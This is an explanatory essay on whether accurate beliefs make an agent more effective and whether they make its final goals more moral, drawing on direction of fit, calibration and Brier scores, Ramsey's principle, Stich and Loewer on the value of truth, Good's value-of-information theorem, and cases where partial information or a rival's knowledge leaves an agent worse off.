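# Do accurate beliefs make an agent more effective, and do they make its goals more moral?

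## What are accurate beliefs, effective action and moral goals?

Accurate beliefs match the way things are. Philosophers since Plato have argued over whether such beliefs only help people get what they want or also lead them to want better things. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates treats virtue as a kind of knowledge, so that nobody who really knows what is good would choose what is bad. In the eighteenth century, David Hume thought that people use reason to find out facts and means, while their passions supply the aims. Decision theorists later worked out mathematically how much an agent gains by learning something before it chooses, and psychologists tested whether good reasoners do better in life. Philosophers have also asked the question about machines. Nick Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit on what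 it could ultimately want.

It is easy to run two questions together here. A burglar who learns which week a family will be away becomes a better burglar. Whether he would still want to be one if he knew more, say about what a break-in does to the people who live in the house, is a separate question and a harder one. Keeping the two apart takes a few distinctions, and the first is between believing something and wanting it. (An agent, in what follows, is anything that has beliefs and goals and acts on them.)

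### Belief and desire

Philosophers commonly separate beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit", a phrase associated with a story Elizabeth Anscombe told in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up with the same words on them, but a mismatch between list and basket means something different in each case. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that the detective corrects the mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper by changing what is in the basket.

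A belief is mistaken if it does not match the world, but a desire is not mistaken merely because the world does not match it. For example, someone who believes that malaria no longer exists is mistaken, while someone who wants malaria to stop existing is not, even though the disease still exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* groups suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire.

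A desire is not mistaken merely because the world doesn't match it, though it may be wrong for another reason. Suppose a man wants his rich aunt dead. If he believed she was dead, the fact that she is alive would make his belief mistaken, but it doesn't make his desire mistaken. Nearly everyone thinks there is something wrong with wanting her dead. If they are right, the reason must be something other than the fact that she is alive.

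Direction of fit works less well as a full definition. In 1994, Michael Smith tried to explain the metaphor in psychological terms. Roughly, he proposed that a belief tends to disappear when the person has a contrary perception, whereas a desire tends to survive it and move the person to change things. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, respond with cases that don't fit this account. Fred is sure that it will not rain, and he stays sure even when he sees huge black clouds coming and admits that it looks like rain. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but stops wanting them to win once they start losing. Smith's account implies that Fred should lose his belief and Sue should keep her desire.

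Sobel and Copp also argue that Smith's account is circular. If the perception that is meant to drive out the old belief is only an appearance, the person can dismiss it, as an experienced driver dismisses the "puddles" that shimmer on a hot dry road. If it is an appearance that the person accepts as true, it already involves a belief, so Smith has used belief to explain belief.

This is a good case against using direction of fit to say what beliefs and desires *are*. It does less damage to the modest point about fault, since Sobel and Copp themselves accept that different norms govern belief and desire. Sue's example also matters because a fact changed what she wanted. *Direction of Fit* (2013), in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, reports that some philosophers have hoped to use direction of fit to support Hume's view that no belief, even a belief about what is right, can move anyone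 to act without the help of a desire. The modest point does not establish Hume's view, because the fact that a desire is not mistaken when the world fails to match it implies nothing about what makes desires come and go.

### What makes a belief accurate

A belief that a person either has or lacks is accurate if it is true. It doesn't have to be knowledge in the philosopher's stricter sense, which also requires good grounds. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larisa will get there just as surely as one who knows the way. When knowledge makes an agent more effective, most of the benefit usually comes from the belief being true.

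Many beliefs come in degrees, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) measures the strength of a belief, usually called a "credence", on a scale from 0 to 1. A credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow is not simply true or false, whether or not it rains. One way to check many credences together is to see whether they are *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often propositions of that kind are true. A credence of 0.2 in a proposition is calibrated if one-fifth of the propositions of that kind are true.

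Weather forecasts are the standard example, because forecasters publish so many probabilities and the outcomes are known within days. Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that weather forecasters in American forecasting programmes can give reliable probabilities. Bickel and Kim (2008) found mixed results in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, which compared 14 months of the channel's rain forecasts with the weather at 42 places in the United States. Near-term forecasts between 40 and 90 per cent were well calibrated, so it rained about six times in ten when the forecast was 60 per cent. Forecasts below 30 per cent and above 90 per cent were not well calibrated, and overall the channel tended to overstate the chance of rain, especially from April to September.

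Calibration alone is not enough for accuracy. If it rains on 50 days out of 100, a forecaster who says "50 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell the wet days from the dry ones. A second forecaster says "90 per cent" on 50 of the days, and it rains on 45 of them. On the other 50 days he says "10 per cent", and it rains on 5. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are much closer to what happened. Meteorologists measure this closeness with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better, and the first forecaster scores 0.25 while the second scores 0.09. A person's credences are therefore accurate to the extent that they are high for what turns out to be true and low for what turns out to be false.

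### Goals, and two ways of being rational about them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants only because it believes this will lead to something else it wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* makes a similar distinction about value, but allows one thing to have both kinds. Cash is good only for what it can get you. Health is useful too, but people also care about it for itself. Someone who wants to be healthy partly for its own sake therefore has a final goal, even if good health also brings other benefits.

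Think of a man who gets up at six to catch a bus, so as to reach a clinic, so as to have his knee treated, so as to be out of pain. Ask "what for?" at each step and the answers run out at the pain. Now he learns that the clinic has moved across town. He stops wanting to catch that bus at once. He does not stop wanting to be out of pain. Instrumental goals rest on beliefs about what leads to what, so new information changes them all the time, and the fact that people want different things after learning something does not show that their final goals have changed. (The line can be hard to draw from outside, and sometimes from inside. A person who began saving money to feel secure may end up wanting the money.)

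An agent is *effective* to the extent that it achieves its final goals. A man who catches his bus but arrives at an empty building has achieved an instrumental goal without getting any closer to a final one.

One sort of rationality concerns beliefs and another concerns goals. Epistemic rationality, the first sort, means forming beliefs in ways that make them accurate. A person can be right on a given occasion without it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Steve, who thinks the Yankees are a good baseball team because their pinstriped uniforms look sharp, and Yolanda, who thinks so because she knows their statistics. If they both bet on the Yankees, they do equally well, but Steve's method would also lead him to bet on a bad team with sharp uniforms.

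Instrumental rationality means choosing actions that serve one's goals well, given one's beliefs. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for that person to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to do nothing. Someone can be irrational in this way even with accurate beliefs about tobacco. Rational choices also need accurate beliefs, or luck, to succeed. If a woman wants gin and reasonably but wrongly believes that there is gin in her glass, it is rational for her to take a sip, but she gets no gin.

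Whether being instrumentally rational limits an agent's goals depends partly on how one states the rule, and Way describes the difficulty of stating it. In the simplest version, if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, you ought to take that means. This implies that a student who intends to pass a class, and believes that she can pass only by cheating, ought to cheat, which seems absurd. Christine Korsgaard and Joseph Raz propose instead that you ought to take the means only to ends that you ought to pursue. Their version avoids telling the student to cheat, but it doesn't explain other cases. A man who decides, against his better judgement, to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife still seems to be under some rational pressure to do what the affair requires. If he intends to have the affair but does nothing towards it, he is failing as a chooser, whatever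 his other faults.

A third version, which John Broome and others defend, forbids only the combination of intending an end, believing a means necessary, and not taking that means. The student can comply by giving up on passing. Critics reply that if she cannot give up either the intention or the belief, she can comply only by cheating, and the absurdity returns. The dispute continues, but the case of the affair makes it plausible that people can judge how well someone pursues a goal without approving of the goal.

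### What can be moral or immoral

People call at least four different things "moral" or "immoral": final goals, instrumental goals, acts and outcomes. One of these can be moral when another is not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two reasons for saving a drowning child. One rescuer does not want children to suffer and die, while another does not want to have to give testimony to the police. Both have the instrumental goal of getting the child out of the water, and their acts and outcomes are the same, but their final goals differ.

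The student who cheats has a harmless final goal, such as a career in nursing, but an immoral instrumental goal. A father who unknowingly gives his feverish daughter the wrong medicine has a good final goal but causes a terrible outcome.

In this report, "moral" covers the judgments that most ethical theories share. For example, hurting other people for one's own gain is wrong under theories based on consequences, duties or character. The theories differ on many other cases, which makes those cases poor tests of whether a goal has improved.

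Philosophers also disagree about whether any moral claims are true regardless of what people think. *Moral realism* is the view that some are. On this view, poisoning one's aunt for her money would still be wrong if everyone approved of it. Anti-realists think that morality depends in some way on human attitudes or agreements, or that no moral claims are true at all. Realists and anti-realists can both use the word in the sense just given. When a realist calls one goal better than another, she means that it is closer to what is really right. An anti-realist may mean that it is closer to standards that he and most other people share. They can still agree on which of the two rescuers had the better goal.

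The disagreement does affect what an agent can have accurate beliefs about. If realism is true, an agent can learn facts about right and wrong, as well as facts about chemistry and bus timetables. So the idea that learning improves goals has two forms, one about ordinary facts and one about moral truths. An anti-realist who thinks there are no moral truths can accept only the first.

### Three claims

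With these terms it is possible to state separately three claims that people often make together:

1. More accurate beliefs make an agent more effective.
2. They do this for good and bad goals alike.
3. They make the agent's final goals morally better.

All three claims are about what generally happens, so a single exception doesn't refute any of them. Someone who accepts the first two and thinks that knowledge doesn't change final goals holds what we can call the *amplifier claim*.

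The first claim can be true and the third false. Suppose the man with the rich aunt wants her money, and he puts a powder in her tea that he believes is deadly but is in fact harmless. He then reads a textbook on poisons. His beliefs are now more accurate and his next attempt is more likely to work, but his final goal, a comfortable life for himself, has not changed. This story contains no contradiction, so greater effectiveness does not logically imply better goals.

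That is all the story can prove. Another nephew might read a few pages on how people die of arsenic and no longer want to poison anyone. We can't work out by logic how often this happens or whether the knowledge causes it. The second and third claims could also both be true. Knowledge might help an agent achieve whatever goals it has today, and slowly make those goals more moral. If the change in goals were strong enough, well-informed villains would be rare.

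Evidence for the third claim is hard to get because people can behave better without wanting anything better. Suppose a factory owner pours solvent into a river until he learns that inspectors test the water downstream. This more accurate belief makes him stop, and the river is cleaner, but he wants profit just as he did before. He has only learned that dumping is a bad way to get it. A desire may also not show in what a person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but is not willing to go out and buy one. On the most widely held theory, a desire is a disposition to act, and a person can have a disposition for years without acting on it. To find out whether the factory owner wants a clean river, an observer would have to see what he does after the inspectors lose their funding. Even if he still doesn't dump, he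 may mistakenly believe that someone is checking.

Improved behaviour can also mislead when the goal was good from the start. A doctor two centuries ago might have bled his patients to help them recover, then stopped when he learned that it harmed them. His treatment of them would have improved, but his goal would have stayed the same.

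## Why would accurate beliefs help an agent reach its goals?

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a traveller with a correct opinion about the road to Larisa, but no knowledge of it, can guide others there as well as someone who knows the way. He later says that knowledge still has an advantage, because people who understand why their opinion is correct are less likely to lose it.

The correct opinion is enough because people generally pick actions that would achieve their goals if their beliefs were true. When those beliefs are true, the actions achieve the goals. The guide goes left at a fork because he wants to get to Larisa and believes that the left-hand road leads there. If it does, going left gets him there. A guide with a false opinion can still reach Larisa, but he needs some luck, such as meeting a shepherd who tells him the right way.

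### Are true beliefs enough?

In 1927, Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, suggested a closer tie between truth and success. He considered a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful to the chicken if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey therefore proposed that we could call this behaviour a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, and call the belief true if the behaviour is useful.

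Ramsey meant this only for simple beliefs, but in 1990 J. T. Whyte extended it to all beliefs. Dokic and Engel, in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* (2004), use the name "Ramsey's Principle" for Whyte's version, which says that if a belief is true, acting on it will get you what you want. Philosophers have built a theory called "success semantics" on this principle. It defines what a belief is about as the condition that would make actions based on it succeed, whatever the agent wanted. For example, the belief that there is water in a jug might lead one person to drink from it, another to water a plant and a third to put out a small fire. All these actions succeed if there is water in the jug, so that is what the belief is about.

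If Whyte is right, an agent that acts only on true beliefs never fails. Simon Blackburn objected that a person can have one fact right and still fail because his other beliefs are false. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, gives the standard answer, which is to consider all the beliefs behind an action together. The belief that the cookies are in the cupboard helps guarantee success only alongside other true beliefs, such as the belief that the cupboard is in the kitchen.

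Robert Brandom's objection that "ignorance is no less a threat than error" to practical success is harder to answer. In Nanay's illustration, a man wants some cookies and has true beliefs about which cupboard holds them and where that cupboard is. But the cupboard is locked, so he gets no cookies. He had no false belief about the lock, because he had never thought about it. John Perry made a similar point about gravity. A person who reaches for a glass of water succeeds partly because gravity keeps the water in the glass, but it would be odd to credit everyone who takes a drink with a belief about how strong gravity is.

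Whyte replied that everyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. If so, the man at the cupboard did have a false belief. Nanay argues that this reply fails however one understands the extra belief. If it is whatever belief people need before they are willing to act, it is too weak to guarantee success, because people often try things they think have only a fair chance of working, and they can be right about that chance and still fail. If instead it is whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, the principle becomes true by definition and explains nothing.

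Dokic and Engel defend the principle in another way, by comparing action with seeing. A woman who sees through the window that it is raining is also in a position to know that her eyes are working. She didn't have to check them first, and she may never think about them. Similarly, they argue, a woman who lifts a glass is in a position to know that it wasn't glued to the table. She knows this only implicitly, in that she could justify the belief from her experience of lifting the glass if the question came up. So a successful action does come with justified beliefs about everything that could have stopped it, even though the agent hasn't formed most of them.

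This may rescue the principle as a theory of what beliefs are about, but it doesn't help someone whose glass is stuck. She could find out whether the glass was free only by trying to lift it, so she could not have used that knowledge to decide whether to reach for it. Brandom is therefore right about the practical question. Someone with a few beliefs, all of them true, can fail repeatedly because of things she has never considered. Accurate beliefs guarantee success only when they cover everything the action depends on, or when nothing they leave out happens to interfere.

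### Would some other kind of belief serve better?

Stephen Stich doubts that truth matters much to us. Psychological experiments in which bright people reasoned badly led him to ask what would count as reasoning better. In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich (1991) asks the reader to imagine a genie who can change how we form beliefs, and who offers to give us more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Stich thinks most people would not find this offer especially tempting once they saw clearly what truth is.

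Stich's argument starts from the assumption that a belief is a state of the brain, which can be true only if something links it to a possible state of the world. For example, we ordinarily interpret the belief that Thales, the early Greek philosopher, drank water by linking one part of the brain state to Thales and another part to H2O. But brain states could be matched to the world in countless other ways. One of them would link the second part to "H2O or XYZ", where XYZ is an imaginary liquid that people can't tell apart from water. If Thales had drunk only XYZ, the belief would be false, but it would still be what Stich calls TRUE*. Stich thinks we have our ordinary scheme largely because of cultural and historical accident. With so many alternatives, he sees no reason to expect true beliefs to serve our goals better than TRUE* beliefs or beliefs with some other property of this kind.

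He also gives an example in which a true belief is worse than a false one. Harry plans to take a morning flight that leaves at eight and will crash. If he correctly believes that it leaves at eight, he will catch it and die, but if he mistakenly believes that it leaves at nine, he will miss it and live. We can define a property that differs from truth only in that the belief that Harry's flight leaves at nine has it and the belief that it leaves at eight doesn't. Harry would be better off with beliefs that had this property than with true ones.

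Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic Normativity*, argues that everyone who wants anything at all has a reason to want a mind that produces true beliefs. Whatever people want, they have to compare different ways of getting it, and they need to do so accurately. Selim Berker sets out Kornblith's main example in a class handout, *The Value of True Belief* (2011). Suppose that happiness is the only thing we want for its own sake, and that we have to choose between two toasters. With a mind built to produce true beliefs, we will learn which toaster would serve us better, but if our minds produce whatever beliefs make us happy, we will favor the toaster that is pleasant to think well of and may end up with the worse one.

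Berker finds this argument baffling. A mind that really produced the beliefs most likely to make us happy would give us the truth about toasters if that led to better breakfasts and so to more happiness. It would depart from the truth only where a false belief made us happier overall, so by definition it could never serve us worse than the mind that aims at truth. McGrath makes a similar criticism in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*. False beliefs about oncoming cars and steep drops probably won't help anyone, but false beliefs about oneself, politics or religion might. The most useful mind might therefore produce mostly true beliefs, with false ones in a few areas.

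Berker and McGrath are right that Kornblith hasn't shown that truth is the best property a belief can have. By definition, you would do best with whatever beliefs serve you best, true or not. But it is unclear how anyone could deliberately acquire such beliefs. If Harry's eight o'clock plane is going to crash, he would do well to believe that it leaves at nine, because he would then miss it. But neither he nor anyone who could mislead him for his own good has a reason to bring this belief about without first finding out that the plane will crash.

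Loewer (1993), in *The Value of Truth*, builds his defence of truth around this difficulty. He begins by pointing out that something can be useful even if it turns out badly on a particular occasion. Suppose you win $1,000 if you draw any card other than an ace from a pack, and lose $1,000 if you draw an ace. This is a good bet to accept, even if you then draw an ace. Harry's true belief about his flight is similar, because such beliefs usually get people onto planes that land safely, even though his did not.

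Loewer then calculates what true beliefs are worth. In one of his examples an agent has to choose between two actions and thinks that a certain claim is 60 per cent likely to be true. One action is worth 10 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The other is worth 8 if the claim is false and nothing if it is true. If the agent has to choose straight away, the first of these actions is better, with an expected utility of 6. If the agent can find out whether the claim is true before choosing, it will pick the right action either way, and its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8, or 9.2. The truth is therefore worth 3.2 to it. Now suppose that the agent gets its information from a source that always reports the opposite of the truth, and trusts it. It will choose wrongly every time and end up with nothing. (Loewer has to assume that the agent forgets what kind of source it picked.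 Otherwise it would simply reverse every report.)

Loewer does the same for Harry. In this version Harry thinks that eight and nine are equally likely departure times, and that the eight o'clock plane has a 1 in 50 chance of crashing. He can leave home at seven, early enough for either flight, or have another hour in bed and leave at eight. Loewer gives a value of 10 to leaving at seven and flying safely, 11 to leaving at eight and catching a nine o'clock flight, 8 to missing the plane and 0 to being in the crash. If Harry doesn't ask about the time, his best plan is to leave at seven, with an expected utility of 9.9. If he finds out the true time first, this rises to 10.4. If he gets the wrong time and believes it, it falls to about 9, which is worse than not asking. Loewer's figures show how a true belief can be worth seeking even though it might lead to disaster, although they make a crash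 far too likely and not nearly bad enough.

What if Harry could have whichever belief about the time would lead to the best result? Loewer agrees that this would be better for him than a true belief about the time. But if some god arranged for Harry to believe "nine" whenever the eight o'clock plane was doomed, Harry's belief would carry information about the crash as well as about the timetable. It would be fairer to compare it with a true belief about both, and that would serve him just as well. This is a good answer to Stich. The cases where a false belief beats a true one are mostly cases where the agent is also ignorant of something, and learning that other thing would have helped as much as the false belief did. Stich's Genie could still make us an offer worth taking, since he could see in advance which false beliefs would pay. (We would need a true belief about which offer he was making.)

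Loewer acknowledges that his calculations show only that seeking the truth is the best policy by the agent's own probabilities, which can be badly wrong. If the eight o'clock plane was very likely to crash and Harry had no idea, finding out the departure time was a bad policy for him. Loewer relies on experience to support the claim that true beliefs help in the actual world. People who look at an accurate timetable catch more trains, and doctors who do tests before treating patients get better results. He also thinks that creatures who were usually in Harry's position would have died out long before they could invent aeroplanes.

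Wrenn (2010), in *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable*, accepts that many, perhaps most, useful beliefs are true, but denies that they are useful *because* they are true. If one brand of hammer is sturdy and blue, and another is fragile and yellow, the blue hammer is the better buy, but its colour doesn't help it drive in nails. Wrenn thinks truth may similarly accompany a belief's usefulness without contributing to it.

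The usual argument for the usefulness of true beliefs is that if you correctly believe an action will achieve your goal, and you take that action, you achieve your goal. Other true beliefs are useful because you can work out from them what to do. Wrenn replies that people who act on such a belief only *try* to take the action, and they may fail. You may correctly believe that aspirin will cure your headache but take a sugar pill because a prankster has switched the contents of the bottle, or correctly believe that the crowd will cheer if you hit the bull's-eye but miss it. People also make mistakes in reasoning, so they can start from true beliefs and reach a false one about what to do.

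Wrenn therefore calls a belief about how to achieve a goal "helpful" if a person who acted on it would in fact achieve the goal. The dart player's belief about the crowd is true but unhelpful, and some false beliefs are helpful because people who act on them get what they wanted by accident. Someone who succeeds by acting on a true and helpful belief would still have succeeded if the belief had been false, as long as it was still helpful. Once we know that her belief is helpful, learning that it is also true tells us nothing more about whether she will succeed. Wrenn concludes that the truth of the belief did not cause her success.

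But the same reasoning would show that sturdiness doesn't make hammers useful. We can call a hammer "effective" if the person who swung it would drive in the nail. Some sturdy hammers are not effective, because their owners keep missing, and some fragile ones are effective, because they hold together just long enough. Once we know that a hammer is effective, knowing that it is sturdy doesn't help us predict whether the nail will go in. Yet Wrenn himself says that sturdiness is what helps a hammer drive nails. He considers the objection that his helpful beliefs are an artificial class, and answers that truth is just as artificial, since the links between brain states and the world are so jumbled. But a jumbled property can still cause things. The problem with "helpful" is that Wrenn defines it by the success that truth is supposed to explain. Nanay made a similar objection to Whyte's appeal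 to a belief that nothing will get in the way.

So the claim that accurate beliefs make an agent more effective holds, but in a weaker form than Whyte's. True beliefs improve an agent's chances of success without guaranteeing it, and only when they bear on something the agent has to decide. Berker gives the example of someone whose only goal is to count the blades of grass in Harvard Yard. A true belief about the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets, will not help this person count.

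### Learning before choosing

Most beliefs about uncertain things come in degrees, and Ramsey's Principle doesn't cover these. Dokic and Engel borrow an example from Whyte about a person whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.5 and who stays at home to avoid risking a wet picnic. A credence of 0.5 is neither true nor false, so its truth cannot explain whether staying at home succeeded. Degrees of belief need a different argument, and a mathematical one exists. It covers both ignorance and error, because someone who knows nothing about the weather has a middling credence in rain, and someone who is mistaken has a credence that is too high or too low.

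In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised a puzzle about betting on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given many other facts about the race as well. On the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, both figures are correct, each relative to its own evidence. Everyone would rather bet using the figure based on more evidence, but if both are correct, it is hard to say why.

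In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that if an agent loses nothing by making an observation before it chooses, its expected utility is at least as high if it observes first as if it chooses straight away. Its expected utility is strictly higher if there is any chance that the observation will lead it to a better choice.

The proof is short. Call the action that looks best now B. The observation has several possible results, and the agent thinks that each result e has a probability P(e). Write U(A, e) for the expected utility of an action A once the agent has learned e. Before the observation, the expected utility of any action is the average of what it would be after each result, weighted by how likely the results are. So:

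- Expected utility of choosing now = the sum, over all results e, of P(e) × U(B, e)
- Expected utility of learning first = the sum, over all results e, of P(e) × the highest U(A, e) that any available action A has

After every result, the agent can ignore what it learned and still choose B, so the highest figure can't be lower than U(B, e). Each term in the sum for learning first is therefore at least as large as the matching term in the sum for choosing now, so the total is too. The total for learning first is larger if some other action beats B after at least one result that has a chance of occurring.

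Others saw this before Good. Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages from the 1920s, which Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931, as Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. The statistician L. J. Savage proved a version in 1954.

The proof depends on several assumptions, and Skyrms is unusually clear about what they are:

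- The observation is free. If it costs money or time, the agent has to subtract that from the benefit.
- Making the observation doesn't change the situation. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and keeps assuring Abbott that it is. When the time comes to light it, he explains that he is sure it's dry because he lit it a little while ago.
- The agent is certain that it will update its beliefs properly. This means that after learning e, its credence in anything will be what its credence in that thing, given e, was before. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. He has no reason to want the experiment.
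- The agent is certain that it will then choose the best action by its new beliefs. A compulsive loser, who learns correctly and then picks the worst option on purpose, does not benefit from learning.
- The agent works out expected utilities in the way that Savage did, by first listing the ways the world might be and how likely each is, and then asking what each action would lead to in each case.

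Real situations sometimes break these assumptions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, says that Good's conclusion is clearly false as a general claim. But some of the assumptions can be relaxed. People often learn things without becoming certain of them. A glance at a dark sky might raise someone's credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.6 without establishing any particular fact she could write down. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, shows that the theorem still holds for an agent that learns from such uncertain evidence. Skyrms extends it to cases where the agent can say almost nothing in advance about what it will learn. The agent mainly has to trust the learning process, meaning that its credence now equals the average of the credences it thinks it might end up with.

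Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem only concerns what the agent expects, by its own probabilities, before it makes the observation. If those probabilities are far from the truth, the agent may be wrong to expect that learning will help, as Loewer pointed out about Harry. Hosiasson's paper partly addresses this problem. She considered someone who makes a long series of bets and whose probabilities match how often the events actually happen, like those of a well-calibrated weather forecaster. Torsell explains that such a person will win, and not just expect to win, at least as much with more information as with less.

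### What a weather forecast is worth

Suppose that carrying an umbrella is a nuisance that costs you 1, getting wet costs 5, and the chance of rain is 0.3.

| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it at home | −5 | 0 | −1.5 |

You should carry the umbrella. If you can see a perfect forecast first, you carry the umbrella only on the 30 per cent of days when it forecasts rain, losing 1 each time, and lose nothing on the other days. Your expected utility rises from −1 to −0.3, so the forecast is worth 0.7 to you, and you should be willing to give up anything less than that to see it. Over 100 days with 30 wet ones, you would carry the umbrella 30 times instead of 100 and never get wet.

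A forecast doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose that it is right 80 per cent of the time, on wet days and dry days alike. When it forecasts rain, the chance of rain is about 63 per cent, so you carry the umbrella. When it forecasts a dry day, the chance of rain is just under 10 per cent, and you leave the umbrella at home and occasionally get soaked. Your expected utility is −0.68, so this forecast is worth 0.32. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, the chance of rain is still 22 per cent after it forecasts a dry day. That is enough to make the umbrella worth carrying, so you carry it whatever the forecast is, and the forecast is worth nothing to you. It does contain some information about the weather, but not enough to change what you do. (Someone with a different decision to make might find it useful, and in the 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when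 one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision.)

Similarly, an inaccurate belief lowers your expected utility only if it leads you to make a worse choice. Suppose that leaving your umbrella at home has an expected utility of −5 times the chance of rain, and carrying it has a utility of −1. The umbrella is then worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 0.2. If you believe the chance is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, you will leave the umbrella at home, and your true expected utility will be −1.5 instead of −1. If you believe the chance is 0.25, or even 0.9, you will carry the umbrella, just as you would if you knew the real chance, so the mistake doesn't lower your expected utility.

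In any single decision, an accurate belief therefore helps only if it changes what you choose. Small inaccuracies can still matter, because different decisions change at different probabilities. A farmer might put off cutting hay if the chance of rain is above 0.1, while a cricket club might not call off a match until it is above 0.6. If the chance is 0.3, believing it is 0.25 makes no difference to either of them, but it would mislead someone whose plans change at 0.28.

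We can calculate the average loss from an inaccurate belief across many such decisions. Suppose that getting caught in the rain is a loss of 1 and protecting yourself is a loss of between 0 and 1. Protecting yourself is worthwhile when the chance of rain is higher than the loss from protection. A person who thinks the chance of rain is 0.1 when it is really 0.3 makes the wrong choice whenever the loss from protection is between 0.1 and 0.3. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally common, she loses an extra 0.02 per decision on average, which is half the square of her error of 0.2. A person who thinks the chance is 0.25 loses only an extra 0.00125, a sixteenth as much. Small errors cause little loss on average, but the loss is not zero for someone who makes many different decisions.

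The Brier score is also an average of squared differences. For people whose costs are spread out in this way, the average cost of relying on a forecaster is half the sum of the forecaster's Brier score and the proportion of days on which it rains. If it rains on half the days, people who rely on the forecaster who always says "50 per cent", whose score is 0.25, lose an average of 0.375 a day. People who rely on her colleague, whose score is 0.09, lose 0.295.

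## When can a more accurate belief make an agent less successful?

A traveller thinks that the trip to the station takes 20 minutes and that his train leaves at 9:00. In fact, the trip takes 40 minutes and the train leaves at 9:20. He sets out at 8:40, arrives at 9:20 and just catches it. If a neighbour had told him only the true departure time, he would have set out at 9:00, arrived at 9:40 and missed it.

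In *The Ways of Error* (2009), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher describes a similar case. A man has to throw the left switch when a light turns green and the right switch when it turns red. He confuses red with green and left with right, so he throws the correct switch every time. If someone cured only his colour confusion, he would throw the wrong switch every time.

### Correcting one error and leaving another

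Good's theorem concerns only what an agent expects by its own probabilities, so the traveller isn't a counterexample. He would have welcomed his neighbour's news, because by his own estimate it gave him another 20 minutes at home. That estimate was wrong because he was still mistaken about the trip. Loewer points out that only partial information can make an agent do worse in this way. Information that settles everything the choice depends on can't, however bad the agent's earlier probabilities were. If the neighbour had corrected both mistakes, the traveller would have set out at 8:40, as he did before either was corrected.

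Half-corrections are often harmless. If the traveller had learned only how long the trip takes, he would have left at 8:20 and spent 20 minutes on the platform. And if two errors are unrelated, and neither tends to go in one direction, removing one of them makes the total error smaller on average. (The average square of the total falls by the average square of the error removed.)

The danger is greater when someone has learned from results, because errors that cancel out don't show up in the results. Suppose a cook's oven runs 20 degrees hotter than its dial, and she has found by trial and error that bread bakes best with the dial at 200. She concludes that bread needs 200 degrees, when it needs 220. If she gets an accurate thermometer, she will bake at an actual 200 degrees and her bread will come out pale.

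It is also debatable whether the traveller's beliefs became more accurate overall. Before he spoke to his neighbour, he correctly believed that he would catch the train if he left at 8:40. Afterwards he wrongly believed that he could leave at 9:00 and still catch it. He knew more about the timetable, but the belief he acted on had become less accurate.

### When other people know what you know

Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, works through a game from a textbook by Martin Osborne in which a player does better by staying ignorant. The two players, here called Rosa and Carl, choose without seeing each other's choices. Rosa chooses Top or Bottom, and Carl chooses Left, Middle or Right. A fair coin tossed beforehand determines which payoffs apply. Each cell gives Rosa's payoff and then Carl's.

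| | Heads: Left | Heads: Middle | Heads: Right | Tails: Left | Tails: Middle | Tails: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, ⅔ | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, ⅔ | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose neither player knows how the coin landed. If Rosa plays Bottom, Carl gets 2 from Left and an average of 1.5 from Middle or Right. If she plays Top, he gets ⅔ from Left and an average of ½ from Middle or Right. So Left is his best choice whatever she does. Rosa can work this out, so she plays Bottom, and they each get 2.

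Now suppose that Carl learns how the coin landed, and Rosa knows that he has learned it. Whatever Rosa plays, Right is better for him than Left after heads, and Middle is better than Left after tails. Rosa realises that he will never play Left, so Bottom would give her nothing. She plays Top, and they get 1 each. SIPTA's teaching notes *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022) point out that both players would therefore prefer Carl not to learn the result.

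Carl could ignore what he has learned, but Rosa has no reason to believe that he will, because he would gain by breaking any promise to play Left. According to Game Theory 101, a teaching website, ignorance can make a player's cooperation credible. A binding public commitment to play Left would serve Carl as well as ignorance would, and he could then hear the result without losing anything.

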